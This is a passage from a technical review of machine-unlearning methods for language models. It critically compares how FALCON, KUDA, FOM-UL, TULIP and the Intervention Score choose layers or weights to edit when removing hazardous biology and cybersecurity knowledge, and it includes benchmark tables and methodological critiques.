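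$$\mathcal{L}_{WDR} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} - \lambda\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2}.$$

For each method and model, they tried four to six settings with five random seeds each, and plotted the increase in retain loss against the increase in forget loss. Their main comparison was at the point where loss on biology text had risen by 0.4, making the model's perplexity on that text about one and a half times as high as before.

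| Method | Damage to unrelated topics, most entangled model against most disentangled | Same comparison for medicine, chemistry and environment |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times as much | About 4 times as much |
| RMU | About 4 times as much | No clear order |
| WDR | About 1.3 times as much | Same order, but error ranges overlap |

Weighted gradient ascent gave the clearest result. The models fell into the same two groups as on the entanglement measures, and the model trained without SGTM was always damaged most. With WDR, the models' error ranges overlapped on unrelated topics too. WDR's formula doesn't include the forget set, which may be why it benefited least from a model that keeps biology separate from other knowledge.

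The one exception for RMU is the model with 20% SGTM steps, which is among the more entangled models but suffered as little damage as the disentangled group. That could be chance, since there seems to be only one trained model at each level, and the five seeds repeat the unlearning but not the training. The last layer may also be the wrong place to measure entanglement for RMU, which edits layers 5 to 7.

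RMU's fourfold difference is also between very small numbers. Its retain losses were about a hundredth of WDR's, so the choice of method mattered much more than the choice of model. But this comparison doesn't measure how thorough the forgetting was, because Wybitul and colleagues ran no relearning test. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, a similar model quickly relearned biology after RMU.

The experiment avoids the main problem with the earlier work because it used the same forget set for every model. But Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't change entanglement alone. SGTM alters the whole course of training and concentrates biology in the reserved weights. Perhaps biology was easier to unlearn from the disentangled models because an unlearning method only had to disrupt this small group of weights, which held much of it. Measuring how much of each update fell on the reserved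 weights would help distinguish this explanation from the effect of lower entanglement. It would also help to apply SGTM to a random collection of articles as a control and then unlearn biology, since this would change training in a similar way without separating biology from other topics.

Even so, this is the best evidence so far that entanglement causes damage. It also fits with Lee and colleagues' finding that knowing where planted facts were stored gave no clear advantage. The unlearning methods here did less harm in the disentangled models, though they used no information about where the biology knowledge was stored. How well a model separates a topic from its other knowledge may matter more than whether researchers can locate that topic.

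### From a score to a choice of weights

A developer could use an entanglement score to decide which of two models will be safer to apply unlearning to, or whether a proposed forget set is too close to knowledge that people need. But Wybitul and colleagues warn that the scores' absolute values are not comparable between different pairs of topics, so nobody can yet name a score above which unlearning is too risky.

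The score can't help a developer choose which parameters to edit, because it gives the same number for a model and a pair of topics whether the developer plans to edit layers 5 to 7, the last three layers or a random tenth of the weights. Wybitul and colleagues used RMU to edit the same three layers in all six of their models, so the differences in damage reflect differences between the models, not a better choice of layers. To guide that choice, a measure would have to vary within a single model, and editing the layers with less overlap would have to cause less damage. The mutual information between forget and retain representations meets the first condition when it is calculated layer by layer.

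## Can a measurement replace the search over layers?

Four recent methods each use a different measurement to choose layers before unlearning starts. FALCON picks the layer where the forget and retain sets have the least mutual information, and KUDA picks MLPs with a large causal effect on the model's answers. FOM-UL compares the sizes of two gradients, and TULIP finds where each answer becomes readable inside the model. Each method also has its own loss, so a good final score doesn't show that the measurement chose good layers. Showing that would require the same loss to work better at the chosen layers than at random ones, and about as well as at the best layers from a full sweep.

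### FALCON: the layer with the least shared information

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces our uncertainty about another. Let $F_\ell$ and $R_\ell$ stand for the activations that forget texts and retain texts produce at layer $\ell$, and let $H$ stand for entropy, which measures how unpredictable a quantity is. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *FALCON*, calculate

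$$I(F_\ell;R_\ell) = H(F_\ell) + H(R_\ell) - H(F_\ell,R_\ell)$$

for every layer and edit the one with the lowest value. The last term is the entropy of the two taken together. If they are unrelated, it equals the sum of the first two terms and the mutual information is zero.

Activations have thousands of dimensions, too many for a direct estimate of their entropy. Hu and colleagues therefore keep only the directions along which the activations vary most, enough to account for 95% of the variance. They then place a smooth bump on each data point and add up the bumps to estimate how densely the points are packed. With $N$ points in $d$ dimensions and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the width of each bump is

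$$h = \sigma N^{-1/(d+4)}.$$

For 1,000 texts and 50 dimensions, $h$ is about $0.88\sigma$. Each bump is then nearly as wide as the whole cloud of points, so the estimate is very coarse.

A more basic problem is that mutual information requires paired data. The heights and weights of a thousand people have high mutual information because each height belongs with a particular weight. If we shuffle the weights, the mutual information falls to about zero, even though both lists still contain the same numbers. But no particular Wikipedia article belongs with a given virology paper, and Hu and colleagues don't explain how they match the two sets. If they match them at random, the true mutual information is zero at every layer, and any differences between layers come from estimation error. Those errors might still vary with depth in a useful way, but they wouldn't measure whether the two sets of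 activations overlap, which is what the variance score and MMD are meant to measure.

The rule also doesn't account for how much of the target knowledge a layer holds. If a layer produced the same activations for every biology text, those activations would have zero mutual information with anything else, so the rule would select that layer even though it carries no information about biology.

In all three models that Hu and colleagues tested, the estimates were generally lowest in the early layers. Their most direct evidence for the rule comes from Mistral-7B, where they compared the layers with the lowest and highest estimates. The cosine between the forget and retain gradients stayed closer to zero at the layer with the lowest estimate, while at the other layer it fluctuated widely and was often negative. When the cosine is negative, a step towards forgetting harms retention. However, this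 comparison covers only two layers, and the difference might come from their depth rather than their estimates.

The unlearning results can't separate the layer rule from the rest of the method:

| Model | Method | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None | 63.7% | 43.8% | 58.1% |
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 34.5% | 28.9% | 57.4% |
| Zephyr-7B | FALCON | 26.7% | 25.3% | 57.4% |
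| Yi-6B-Chat | None | 65.4% | 42.6% | 61.8% |
| Yi-6B-Chat | RMU | 50.8% | 33.5% | 59.6% |
| Yi-6B-Chat | FALCON | 27.7% | 25.3% | 60.3% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 66.9% | 41.9% | 59.7% |
| Mistral-7B | RMU | 31.1% | 25.5% | 57.4% |
| Mistral-7B | FALCON | 28.0% | 24.3% | 57.9% |

FALCON did better than RMU in all three models, but Hu and colleagues ran RMU at layer 7. They say that Li and colleagues' search and their own estimates both led to this layer. If FALCON also edited layer 7 or one close to it, its advantage came from something other than the choice of layer, probably its loss. That loss pushes the forget set's activations away from their old directions and towards new ones. When Hu and colleagues replaced it with a squared-distance loss in Yi-6B-Chat, accuracy on WMDP rose from 27.5% to 50.7%, so most of the forgetting disappeared. They did not try changing the layer.

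The measurement also depends on the retain set, which was Wikipedia text. A layer can share little information with that general text and still be important for ordinary biology. In Yi-6B-Chat, overall MMLU accuracy fell by only 1.6 points, but accuracy fell from 77.7% to 67.7% on high-school biology and from 67.3% to 58.1% on professional medicine.

When there is more than one forget topic, FALCON adds the mutual information between the topics, multiplied by a weight $\eta$, and minimises the total. If $\eta$ is positive, this favours layers where biology and cybersecurity share little. But Hu and colleagues describe sharing as an advantage, because one update can then remove both topics. Someone also has to choose $\eta$, the learning rate, the number of steps and the balance between forgetting and retention. Hu and colleagues set that balance with weights of 0.8 and 1.2 when the gradients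 agreed, and 0.2 and 1.8 when they conflicted.

### KUDA: layers with a large causal effect

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KUDA*, look for the layers that contribute most to factual answers. They use causal tracing, but restore only the output of one MLP at a time. A layer's causal effect is the average gain in the right answer's probability,

$$CE_\ell = \overline{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}},$$

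where the bar is an average over prompts and token positions.

They run this once per model, on 1,000 general factual statements, because tracing every new forget set would take too long and they found that the scores were distributed similarly across datasets. The results can be reused, but the rule therefore chooses the same layers for virology as for Harry Potter. Those layers may be just as important for the facts that the model should keep.

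KUDA then chooses a run of consecutive layers to edit. It takes the layers with the highest scores as candidates, starts from the middle one in order of depth, and builds a window around it. If more than half of the layers in the window are candidates, KUDA edits the whole window. Otherwise, it moves to the next deeper candidate. For example, suppose the ten candidates are layers 2 to 10 and layer 20. The sixth is layer 7, and a window of four around it covers layers 6 to 9. All four are candidates, so KUDA edits them.

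The rule already includes some of what Fang and colleagues learned by trying different layers, since the causal scores alone don't imply starting from the middle. They had found that even among layers with high scores, the first and last of these were poor choices.

Fang and colleagues compared editing layers 6–9 with editing layers 3–6, 12–15, 21–24, 3–9 and 14–20. The middle and deep groups failed to remove the target knowledge effectively, while layers anywhere between 4 and 9 worked well, with only minor differences. This is better evidence than Hu and colleagues provide, because the loss stayed the same while the layers changed. But the layers that worked were early and also had large causal effects, so either property could explain the result. Hase and colleagues had found that the choice of layer explained far more about an edit's success than the tracing effect did. Fang and colleagues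 could have separated the two explanations by editing early layers with small effects or late layers with large ones.

A large effect may also show where the model expresses a fact rather than where it looks the fact up. KUDA's score averages over all positions, so it combines effects at the subject with effects at the end of the prompt, where the model produces the answer. Fang and colleagues try to reduce this problem by scoring MLPs separately from attention, but later MLPs can also help express an answer.

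In Zephyr-7B, KUDA and RMU gave almost the same results. Accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions was 29.9% after KUDA and 29.2% after RMU, and MMLU accuracy was 57.1% and 56.9%. The difference was much larger in Qwen3-8B, a newer model. KUDA lowered biosecurity accuracy from 74.2% to 28.4% and MMLU from 73.0% to 68.9%, while RMU lowered them to 36.5% and 60.0%. Perhaps KUDA chose better layers in Qwen, but it also uses a different loss and filters its updates to protect retained knowledge. It changes only the matrix of value vectors in each layer. Its success is surprising because *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* had found that matrix to be a poor target. Running RMU at KUDA's layers in Qwen would show how much the location contributed.

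Tracing Zephyr took 2 hours and 10 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for one pass of unlearning over the WMDP data. A 32-layer model has 29 possible windows of four layers, so one pass on each would take about 2 hours and 53 minutes, plus the time needed to set up and score each run. For a single forget set, tracing therefore saves only about 43 minutes plus the setup and scoring time. It saves more if the developer reuses the result for many forget sets.

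KUDA still requires tuning $\beta$, which controls the strength of forgetting, and $\tau$, which controls how strictly it protects the retain set. Fang and colleagues first fix $\beta$ and lower $\tau$ until forgetting becomes too weak, then choose a slightly higher $\tau$ and try three values of $\beta$. With five values of $\tau$, this takes at most eight runs, compared with 15 for trying every combination. The method also requires choosing the window size and the number of candidates.

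### FOM-UL: comparing the sizes of gradients

Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, introduce FOM-UL, which needs much less computation. It takes a small batch from each set, computes the gradients of the forget and retain losses, and gives each layer the score

$$\text{Sig}(\ell) = \frac{\lVert g_f^{(\ell)}\rVert}{\lVert g_r^{(\ell)}\rVert+\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A high score means that the forget loss is sensitive to the layer's weights compared with the retain loss. FOM-UL edits the highest-scoring layers above a threshold, up to a maximum number. If the model still remembers too much, it adds the next layer in the ranking and trains again.

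A layer can have a high ratio of forget gradient to retain gradient because its retain gradient is tiny, and such a layer may have little effect on either set. Suppose one layer has a forget gradient of size 0.1 and a retain gradient of 0.01, while another has gradients of 5 and 1. The first layer's ratio is about 10 and the second's is about 5, but a step of the same size along the forget gradient would change the forget loss 50 times as much in the second layer.

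The score also leaves out the directions of the gradients, so it doesn't show whether forgetting and retention conflict. A model that has memorised the forget set already predicts it well, so its gradients on those texts may be small and noisy in every layer. Ranjan and colleagues calculate the ranking from the original model and don't update it as the model changes.

They do compare the chosen layers with global updates. The scores below, for Llama-3.2-1B, run from 0 to 10 and measure how closely the model's output matches the reference text. Lower scores are better for forgotten material, and higher scores for retained material.

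| Loss | Weights edited | Forgotten material | Retained material |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5.80 | 2.90 |
| Gradient ascent | All | 4.24 | 2.07 |
| Gradient ascent | FOM-UL's layers | 2.96 | 2.42 |
| NPO | All | 2.06 | 2.36 |
| NPO | FOM-UL's layers | 1.58 | 2.34 |

With gradient ascent, the restricted update forgot more and retained more. With NPO, it forgot more but retained slightly less. The methods apparently used the same learning rate, so some of these differences might disappear if each were tuned separately. In another test, updating the highest-ranked layers gave a better trade-off between forgetting and retention than updating only early layers or adding too many layers. The comparisons did not include randomly chosen layers or a full sweep over layers.

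Other parts of the results are hard to trust. In a comparison on BBC news articles and Harry Potter books, the original model and all seven unlearning methods each have the same published averages on both datasets, for all four measures, so at least one set of figures is probably a copying error. Ranjan and colleagues also say that FOM-UL trained 7 million parameters in Llama-2-7B, but a single attention matrix in that model has nearly 17 million. They say they edit matrices inside the selected layers, so either the count is wrong or the edit was smaller than they describe.

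FOM-UL replaces a search over many combinations of layers with a single ranked list. Part of the search remains, because the developer has to train and test the model again each time FOM-UL adds a layer. The developer also has to decide how many layers to start with, how much forgetting is enough, and what step size to use for each of FOM-UL's three losses.

### TULIP: where each answer becomes readable

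The first three rules choose one set of layers for the whole forget set. *TULIP* begins with an experiment that casts doubt on this approach. It uses two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one trained on all of TOFU's invented authors and one trained without 5% of them. On its own, the second model correctly predicted 61% of the tokens in answers about the 5% it never saw, presumably because many words are easy to guess from the surrounding text. The researchers then replaced its internal vector at the last token position with the fully trained model's vector from the same layer, which raised its accuracy to 100%.

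The replacement had to work in the last layers, where the vector almost completely determines the next token, so how early it worked is more informative. For each token that the comparison model got wrong on its own, the researchers found the earliest layer at which the replacement succeeded and kept succeeding at every later layer. This boundary varied widely from token to token. They describe the layers before it as forming the answer and those after it as reading the answer out.

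In real unlearning there is no comparison model, so TULIP estimates the boundary with the logit lens, which multiplies an intermediate vector by the model's output matrix, as if the remaining layers didn't exist, to see which token ranks highest. TULIP picks the earliest layer at which the right token ranks first and stays first in every later layer. The researchers also tried two lenses that need extra training, but the plain logit lens best separated vectors before the true boundary from those after it. The logit lens also needs little computation, since one run of the model provides the vectors for every layer.

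If $h$ is the vector at the chosen layer after normalisation, and $w_t$ is the row of the output matrix for the right token, the forget loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\left(\frac{h\cdot w_t}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert w_t\rVert}\right)^2\right].$$

This is the squared cosine between the two vectors, so minimising it makes them perpendicular and removes the part of $h$ that points towards the answer. A second loss keeps the retain set's vectors close to their original values in every layer.

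TULIP chooses where to calculate the loss rather than a small set of parameters to edit. The forget loss for a token that becomes readable at layer 12 changes layers 1 to 12, and the loss for one that becomes readable at layer 28 changes layers 1 to 28. Over a training run, TULIP can therefore change most of the model. The boundary marks where an answer is ready for output, which may be well after the model looked up the fact. TULIP can still change the lookup layers because its gradient reaches every layer below the boundary.

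### Sweeping the layers and changing the loss

*TULIP* is the only one of the four papers to compare its rule with a sweep over layers. The researchers used the same forget loss on 5% of TOFU's authors, but applied it at one fixed layer for all tokens and varied that layer. The best fixed layer was near the second-last layer, and choosing a layer for each token gave better forgetting than any fixed layer tested. Moving each token's layer a fixed distance up or down from its estimated boundary also made forgetting worse.

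A loss near the top of the model updates almost every layer, so this is also close to a comparison with a global update. However, the researchers ran the sweep only once, on one model and one forget set, and didn't include a random control. A good control would keep the same layers but shuffle them among the tokens. If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from applying the loss at many depths, and each token's boundary wouldn't matter.

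They then used TULIP's layers with other methods' losses, again in a single run on 5% of TOFU. Forget quality is a probability here instead of a logarithm, so values near 1 are best. Utility is the average overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones on material it should keep.

| Loss | Forget quality, original method | Utility, original method | Forget quality, TULIP's layers | Utility, TULIP's layers |
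|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.0000000036 | 0.797 | 0.00012 | 0.944 |
| NPO | 0.394 | 0.859 | 0.545 | 0.945 |
| SimNPO | 0.003 | 0.875 | 0.112 | 0.940 |
| RMU | 0.088 | 0.942 | 0.394 | 0.937 |

With the first three losses, utility rose almost to the level of the model that had never seen the authors, which scored 0.943. This fits the idea that changing the readout layers does unnecessary harm. NPO's gain in forget quality is less convincing, because it was 0.151 in this run and the standard deviation across three runs of ordinary NPO was 0.17. RMU's gain of 0.306 is much larger than its standard deviation of 0.04. RMU's utility hardly changed, probably because it was already close to the maximum.

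Even with TULIP's layers, none of these losses came close to the 0.997 that TULIP's own loss achieved in the same run. The gap between RMU's loss (0.394) and TULIP's (0.997) is larger than RMU's improvement from the new layers. The choice of loss therefore seems to matter at least as much as the choice of layer here.

TULIP's forget quality on Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.89 across three runs when forgetting 5% of the authors, and 0.72 when forgetting 10%. On the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, it scored only 0.16 when forgetting 10%, below the 0.37 of LUNAR, which steers forget-set activations at one layer towards those that accompany refusals. But LUNAR's utility was lower, at 0.76 to TULIP's 0.88. Rounding the 8B model's weights to 4 bits after TULIP reduced forget quality from 0.89 to 0.30, so some of TULIP's changes may be too small to survive compression.

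The researchers tuned one setting, the weight on the forget loss. They searched from 0.01 to 0.05 on TOFU, from 0.1 to 2 on WMDP, and as low as 0.0005 on PISTOL, a benchmark of invented contracts. The rule can choose layers for a new dataset automatically, but the developer would still have to tune the weight.

### When the rules disagree

On Zephyr-7B with WMDP, mutual information and the original search by Li and colleagues both selected layer 7, and KUDA's layers, 6 to 9, include it. But when TULIP tuned RMU for the same model and benchmark, its search selected layers 20 to 25.

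The RMU baseline that TULIP was compared with used a retain set of biology or cybersecurity texts instead of Wikipedia. It also gave the retain loss a weight of 1, while Hu and colleagues used 1,150 on the same model. With so little protection for retained knowledge, edits in early layers may have been too destructive. The baseline was weak, leaving biosecurity accuracy at 45.2% and MMLU at 51.2%, while Hu and colleagues' version at layer 7 reached 34.5% and 57.4%. TULIP left biosecurity accuracy at 37.0% and MMLU at 52.8%, so its advantage over RMU on WMDP might not hold against a better-tuned version.

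This disagreement is a problem for any rule based only on the model. KUDA's causal scores would be the same for both set-ups, even though the best layers for RMU apparently changed. Mutual information and FOM-UL's ratio could change with a new retain set, but not with a different weight on the retain loss alone. TULIP's estimate depends only on the model and the forget set, so neither change would affect it. A rule may therefore need to account for the loss and its settings, or be paired with a loss that works well at the layers it selects.

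### How much searching is left

The table shows which comparisons support each rule, keeping the loss roughly the same.

| Rule | Full sweep | Random layers | Global update |
|---|---|---|---|
| FALCON | No | No | No |
| KUDA | Five other groups of layers | No | No |
| FOM-UL | Early layers and larger sets only | No | Yes |
| TULIP | Yes, one run | No | Yes, with three other losses, one run |

The evidence doesn't show that FALCON's measurement removes any of the search. It matched the layer that Li and colleagues had already found in Zephyr, but Hu and colleagues did not check whether it finds the best layer in a model that nobody has searched. KUDA's rule avoided the middle and deep layers that worked badly, but the common habit of editing layers 5 to 7 would have avoided them too. Those layers fall inside the range that Fang and colleagues found to work, and choosing them requires no measurement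 or search. A measurement would be more useful if it could find good layers in a model where that habit fails. Qwen3-8B is a promising model for testing this because RMU gave poor results there.

FOM-UL may reduce the search to a few steps down a ranked list, but its published results are too unreliable to show that the ranking is good. TULIP has the strongest evidence of having replaced a search over layers, at least for its own loss on one TOFU task.

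Even a perfect rule for choosing layers would leave the other settings to be chosen. With Zhu and colleagues' grid, a developer who knew the right layers would still need 72 RMU runs to tune the retain weight, the strength of the push and the training length.

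## Should parameters be ranked by what they store or by what an update to them would do?

Locating methods look for where knowledge is stored, but a developer needs to know how good the model will be after unlearning restricted to a given set of weights. Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Storage Is Not Strategy* that the developer may not be able to tell this from where the knowledge is stored, so they rank weights by the predicted effect of changing them.

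They judge a set of weights by the model that unlearning produces:

$$J = \text{forgetting gain} - \text{damage to everything else}.$$

Finding the set with the highest $J$ directly would take a full unlearning run for every candidate, so they need a prediction that takes less compute. Before building one, they tested whether the location of the stored knowledge was a good enough predictor.

### The right storage place and the wrong place to edit

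Qian and colleagues taught synthetic facts to Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, by training either some of its own weights (the "backbone") or a LoRA adapter. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a cheap way to fine-tune a large model that Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). It freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two much smaller matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

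If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains nearly 17 million weights. With a rank of 8, $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, so LoRA trains only 65,536 numbers for that matrix. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapter changes nothing until training begins. After training, a developer can add $BA$ to $W_0$ permanently or keep them separate.

The researchers' locator distinguished facts stored in the adapter from facts stored in the backbone with an AUROC of 0.981 out of a maximum of 1. *LACUNA* uses the same measure for localisation precision. They then used NPO to remove each of 36 facts twice, once by editing an adapter and once by editing the backbone. Both edits could change about six million weights and used the same batches, seeds and number of steps. Editing the adapter worked better for 35 of the 36 facts. The better place to edit matched where the fact was stored for only 17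 facts (47%).

That looks like a coin toss, but it follows almost automatically from the adapter's dominance. The published figures suggest that 18 facts were in each place. If so, the results must have been:

| Where the fact was stored | Adapter better to edit | Backbone better to edit |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 17 | 1 |
| Backbone | 18 | 0 |

Where a fact is stored matches the better edit in the top left and bottom right cells, which add up to 17. Because the adapter won 35 times and the backbone only once, this total could only have been 17 or 19, with 19 requiring the backbone's win to be on a backbone fact. Even a perfect locator would have scored one of those two totals, so the agreement rate can't show whether storage affects how well an edit works.

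The size of the adapter's lead is more informative, because the lead should be larger for facts stored in the adapter if storage matters. The lead averaged 0.19, and its correlation with the localisation score was −0.23 (rough 95% interval −0.52 to 0.11, with 36 independent facts). The data are consistent with no relationship and make a strong positive one unlikely, assuming that a higher score means storage in the adapter.

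Hase and colleagues had run into a similar problem with ROME, which worked so well at nearly every layer that tracing had little variation to predict. Even on the artificial task where tracing helped most, they found that always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer. In both studies, a simple rule worked better than a separate measurement for each fact.

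The adapter may have performed better for reasons unrelated to storage. Six million trainable numbers are enough for rank-8 adapters on about 90 matrices of the size above, but for only about a third of one such matrix if its entries are trained directly, so an adapter can make small changes in many more places. Step sizes may also have differed. Hu, Shen and colleagues scale $BA$ by a constant and note that tuning this constant is roughly the same as tuning the learning rate, so the same nominal rate can produce small changes with one kind of edit and large ones with the other.

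The adapter also succeeds only in changing what the model outputs. When a fact is stored in the backbone and unlearning trains an adapter, the backbone weights $W_0$ still contain the fact. Anyone who receives the adapter as a separate file can remove it and recover the original model exactly. Qian and colleagues didn't run a relearning test, the test on which LACUNA's edits to the true storage location had their clearest advantage.

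A fairer test would compare two places that are each the better one to edit about half the time, such as two sets of value vectors of equal size, and check whether storage predicts which is better. Lee and colleagues' experiment with planted facts is closer to this test, and they found no clear benefit from editing the vectors that stored the facts.

### Deriving the Intervention Score

The Intervention Score estimates what one small unlearning step would do if it could change only one group of weights. In the main experiments, each group is a single value vector. Let $u_j$ be the part of the unlearning step that falls on group $j$, so that a step of size $\eta$ changes those weights by $-\eta u_j$. Let $\ell_q$ be the model's loss on some set of test examples $q$, and $g_{q,j}$ the part of its gradient that belongs to the group. For a small step,

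$$\ell_q(\theta - \eta u_j) \approx \ell_q(\theta) - \eta\, g_{q,j}\cdot u_j.$$

The loss therefore changes by about $\eta$ times

$$e_q = -\,g_{q,j}\cdot u_j.$$

Qian and colleagues calculate this effect for four kinds of examples. The forget examples ($F$) should get worse, so a positive $e_F$ is good. The retain examples ($R$) and some further "protected" behaviour that the retain set doesn't cover ($P$) should not get worse, so positive values of $e_R$ and $e_P$ predict damage. Neutral examples ($N$) show whether the step changes the model indiscriminately. The score is

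$$s = \frac{e_F - \max(e_R,\, e_P,\, 0)}{|e_N| + \varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In words, it is the predicted forgetting minus the larger predicted harm, divided by the nonspecific change. For example:

| Group | Forget | Retain | Protected | Neutral | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | (0.8 − 0.3) / 0.5 = 1.0 |
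| B | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | (1.2 − 0.9) / 0.5 = 0.6 |

Group B would produce 50% more forgetting than group A, but it ranks lower because most of that forgetting comes with damage to the retain set. The method adds groups in order of score until it reaches the limit on editable weights.

NPO's first step is the same as gradient ascent's, so without a retain loss $u_j$ is $-g_{F,j}$. The forget effect is then the squared size of the forget gradient, and the retain effect is $g_{F,j}\cdot g_{R,j}$, the product that predicts how much gradient ascent harms the retain set. WAGLE and MemFlex also compare these two gradients. The Intervention Score differs mainly in using the step of whichever loss the developer has chosen. The choice of loss affects which vectors are selected. On a version of TOFU, the vectors selected for NPO and those selected for SimNPO had a Jaccard overlap of about 0.143,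 so each selection shared only about a quarter of its vectors with the other.

Like FOM-UL's ratio of gradients, the formula can give a high score to a group that would achieve almost nothing, because its denominator is tiny. And since the formula uses only the larger harm, a group predicted to damage both retained and protected behaviour by 0.3 gets the same score as one predicted to damage only one of them by 0.3.

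The score also describes only one tiny step, while a run takes 200 steps and changes all the selected groups together. Qian and colleagues deliberately use the raw gradient of the loss, ignoring how the optimiser rescales each weight's step. If the optimiser makes large gradients count for less, the score will overrate groups with large gradients.

### Ten selectors on TOFU

Qian and colleagues compared their method with ten others on their version of TOFU, using Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Each selector could edit about six million weights in the value-vector matrices, which in Llama is about 1,500 of 459,000 vectors, or 0.3%. The table shows how far each selector's $J$ fell below that of the Intervention Score with the selection revised mid-run.

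| Selector | Margin with NPO | Margin with SimNPO |
|---|---|---|
| GRAIL (gradients) | +0.002 | +0.001 |
| FILA (squared gradients on each set) | +0.003 | −0.001 |
| Random | +0.005 | +0.007 |
| AP-MLP (activation patching) | +0.030 | +0.098 |
| Storage | +0.033 | +0.162 |
| Activation-Down | +0.040 | +0.149 |
| Activation | +0.041 | +0.155 |
| MemFlex | +0.095 | +0.210 |
| Projected Causal | +0.111 | +0.132 |
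| WAGLE | +0.136 | +0.298 |

The margin was positive in 19 of 20 cases, but the Intervention Score barely beat random choice, and part of that small lead came from the revision. Without the revision, the margins over random were +0.003 and +0.002, and both GRAIL and FILA did better with SimNPO. The researchers call the margins descriptive because they measured the selections and the revision in different sets of runs and added the results. They give no measure of uncertainty for these margins.

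Random choice also beat seven of the nine other selectors with both losses, including WAGLE by a wide margin. This supports Lee and colleagues' finding on TOFU, with different models and a much smaller editable set. However, Qian and colleagues kept the optimiser the same for every selector, which may have put WAGLE at a disadvantage, since Lee and colleagues needed a much lower learning rate for it than for random vectors.

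### LACUNA data give a different ranking

The results look quite different on LACUNA's 7B model, which contains four kinds of planted personal details. The table shows each selector's average $J$. The scale of $J$ depends on the loss, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

| Selector | NPO | SimNPO | Average of NPO and SimNPO | Gradient difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention Score, no revision | – | – | 4.19 | 102.5 |
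| MemFlex | 6.37 | 1.75 | 4.06 | 103.1 |
| Projected Causal | 6.54 | 1.33 | 3.93 | 109.7 |
| Activation | 6.17 | 1.59 | 3.88 | – |
| Activation-Down | 6.17 | 1.59 | 3.88 | 105.3 |
| WAGLE | 6.25 | 1.47 | 3.86 | 101.0 |
| Storage | 5.84 | 1.49 | 3.66 | 102.2 |
| GRAIL | 5.61 | 1.58 | 3.60 | 103.8 |
| FILA | 5.36 | 1.61 | 3.48 | 104.6 |
| AP-MLP | 5.09 | 1.32 | 3.20 | 98.8 |
| Random | 5.11 | 1.04 | 3.07 | – |

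Random choice has the lowest average score, 1.12 below the Intervention Score. This is among the better evidence in the literature that choosing weights carefully can help. The Intervention Score's leads over MemFlex and Projected Causal are small enough to be due to chance. In a separate comparison with three strong competing methods for each loss, the full method with revision had the higher average in all six cases, by 0.43 to 0.85 with NPO and by 0.50 to 0.57 with SimNPO.

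The best selector depends heavily on the unlearning loss. Projected Causal ranked first of the ten competing selectors with NPO but eighth with SimNPO, while FILA moved from eighth to second. This is a good reason to take the loss into account when choosing parameters, as the Intervention Score does.

With gradient difference, five other selectors did better than the Intervention Score, even with revision. Projected Causal led by 7.1 points. Most of the gap comes from birth cities, where all eight other selectors tested scored 6 to 28 points higher than the Intervention Score. On the other three kinds of detail, the Intervention Score usually led. Birth cities may be different because the model also knows these names from ordinary text, but nobody has tested this.

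If birth cities are left out, which the researchers did only after seeing the results, the full method leads Projected Causal by 0.014 points, although it did worse in five of the nine runs. When they repeated the comparison with new random seeds, Projected Causal led by 0.86 points. In two of the runs on driver's licence numbers, the gap was 17 points in one direction and 10 in the other, so nine runs are far too few to rank methods this close.

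The low score for Storage is weak evidence against editing where the knowledge is, because LACUNA's randomly scattered masks leave little to distinguish one value vector from another. The forget set's masks cover 15% of the weights, so a vector with 4,096 entries should contain about 614 of them, and nearly all vectors should contain between 570 and 660. (The last two blocks contain none.)

### Why a ranking can go out of date

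The Intervention Score uses gradients from the original model, but gradients change during training. With NPO, for instance, a fact stops affecting the update once the model has forgotten it. Suppose vector A affects 90 facts that are easy to forget, and vector B affects 10 that are hard to forget. A may rank higher at the start, but only B is still useful once the model has forgotten the easy facts.

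*Navigating by Old Maps*, from the group behind CLUE, tracked such changes during fine-tuning of Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B. The researchers repeatedly found the circuit for a task and measured how strongly each connection affected the output. If $I_c$ is the effect of connection $c$, the circuit distance is

$$CD = \sum_c \left|I_c^{\text{before}} - I_c^{\text{after}}\right|,$$

which they then normalise. Here are some of the distances for Mistral-7B, in units of 0.00001:

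| Task | Movement in attention | Movement in MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a repeated pattern | 1.65 | 0.84 |
| Reversing a list | 1.54 | 0.74 |
| Factual statements (FEVER) | 1.15 | 0.46 |
| Factual questions (zsRE) | 1.20 | 0.41 |

Circuits moved even when the model already answered the training examples correctly. Attention usually moved more than MLPs did, except on a task about gendered pronouns. The researchers conclude that skills that depend on attention shift location during training, while factual knowledge in MLPs mostly stays where it is.

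They then restricted fine-tuning to the 800 components in the original circuit and compared this with updating 800 random components, with the same mix of attention and MLP. On five tasks, including arithmetic, both did better than a global update, but the circuit had no substantial advantage over the random set. They think the original circuit leaves out components that would have become important later, and that freezing these limits learning. The circuit did better only when they enlarged it to 3,000–3,500 components, nearly 80% of the total, which made the update close to a global one.

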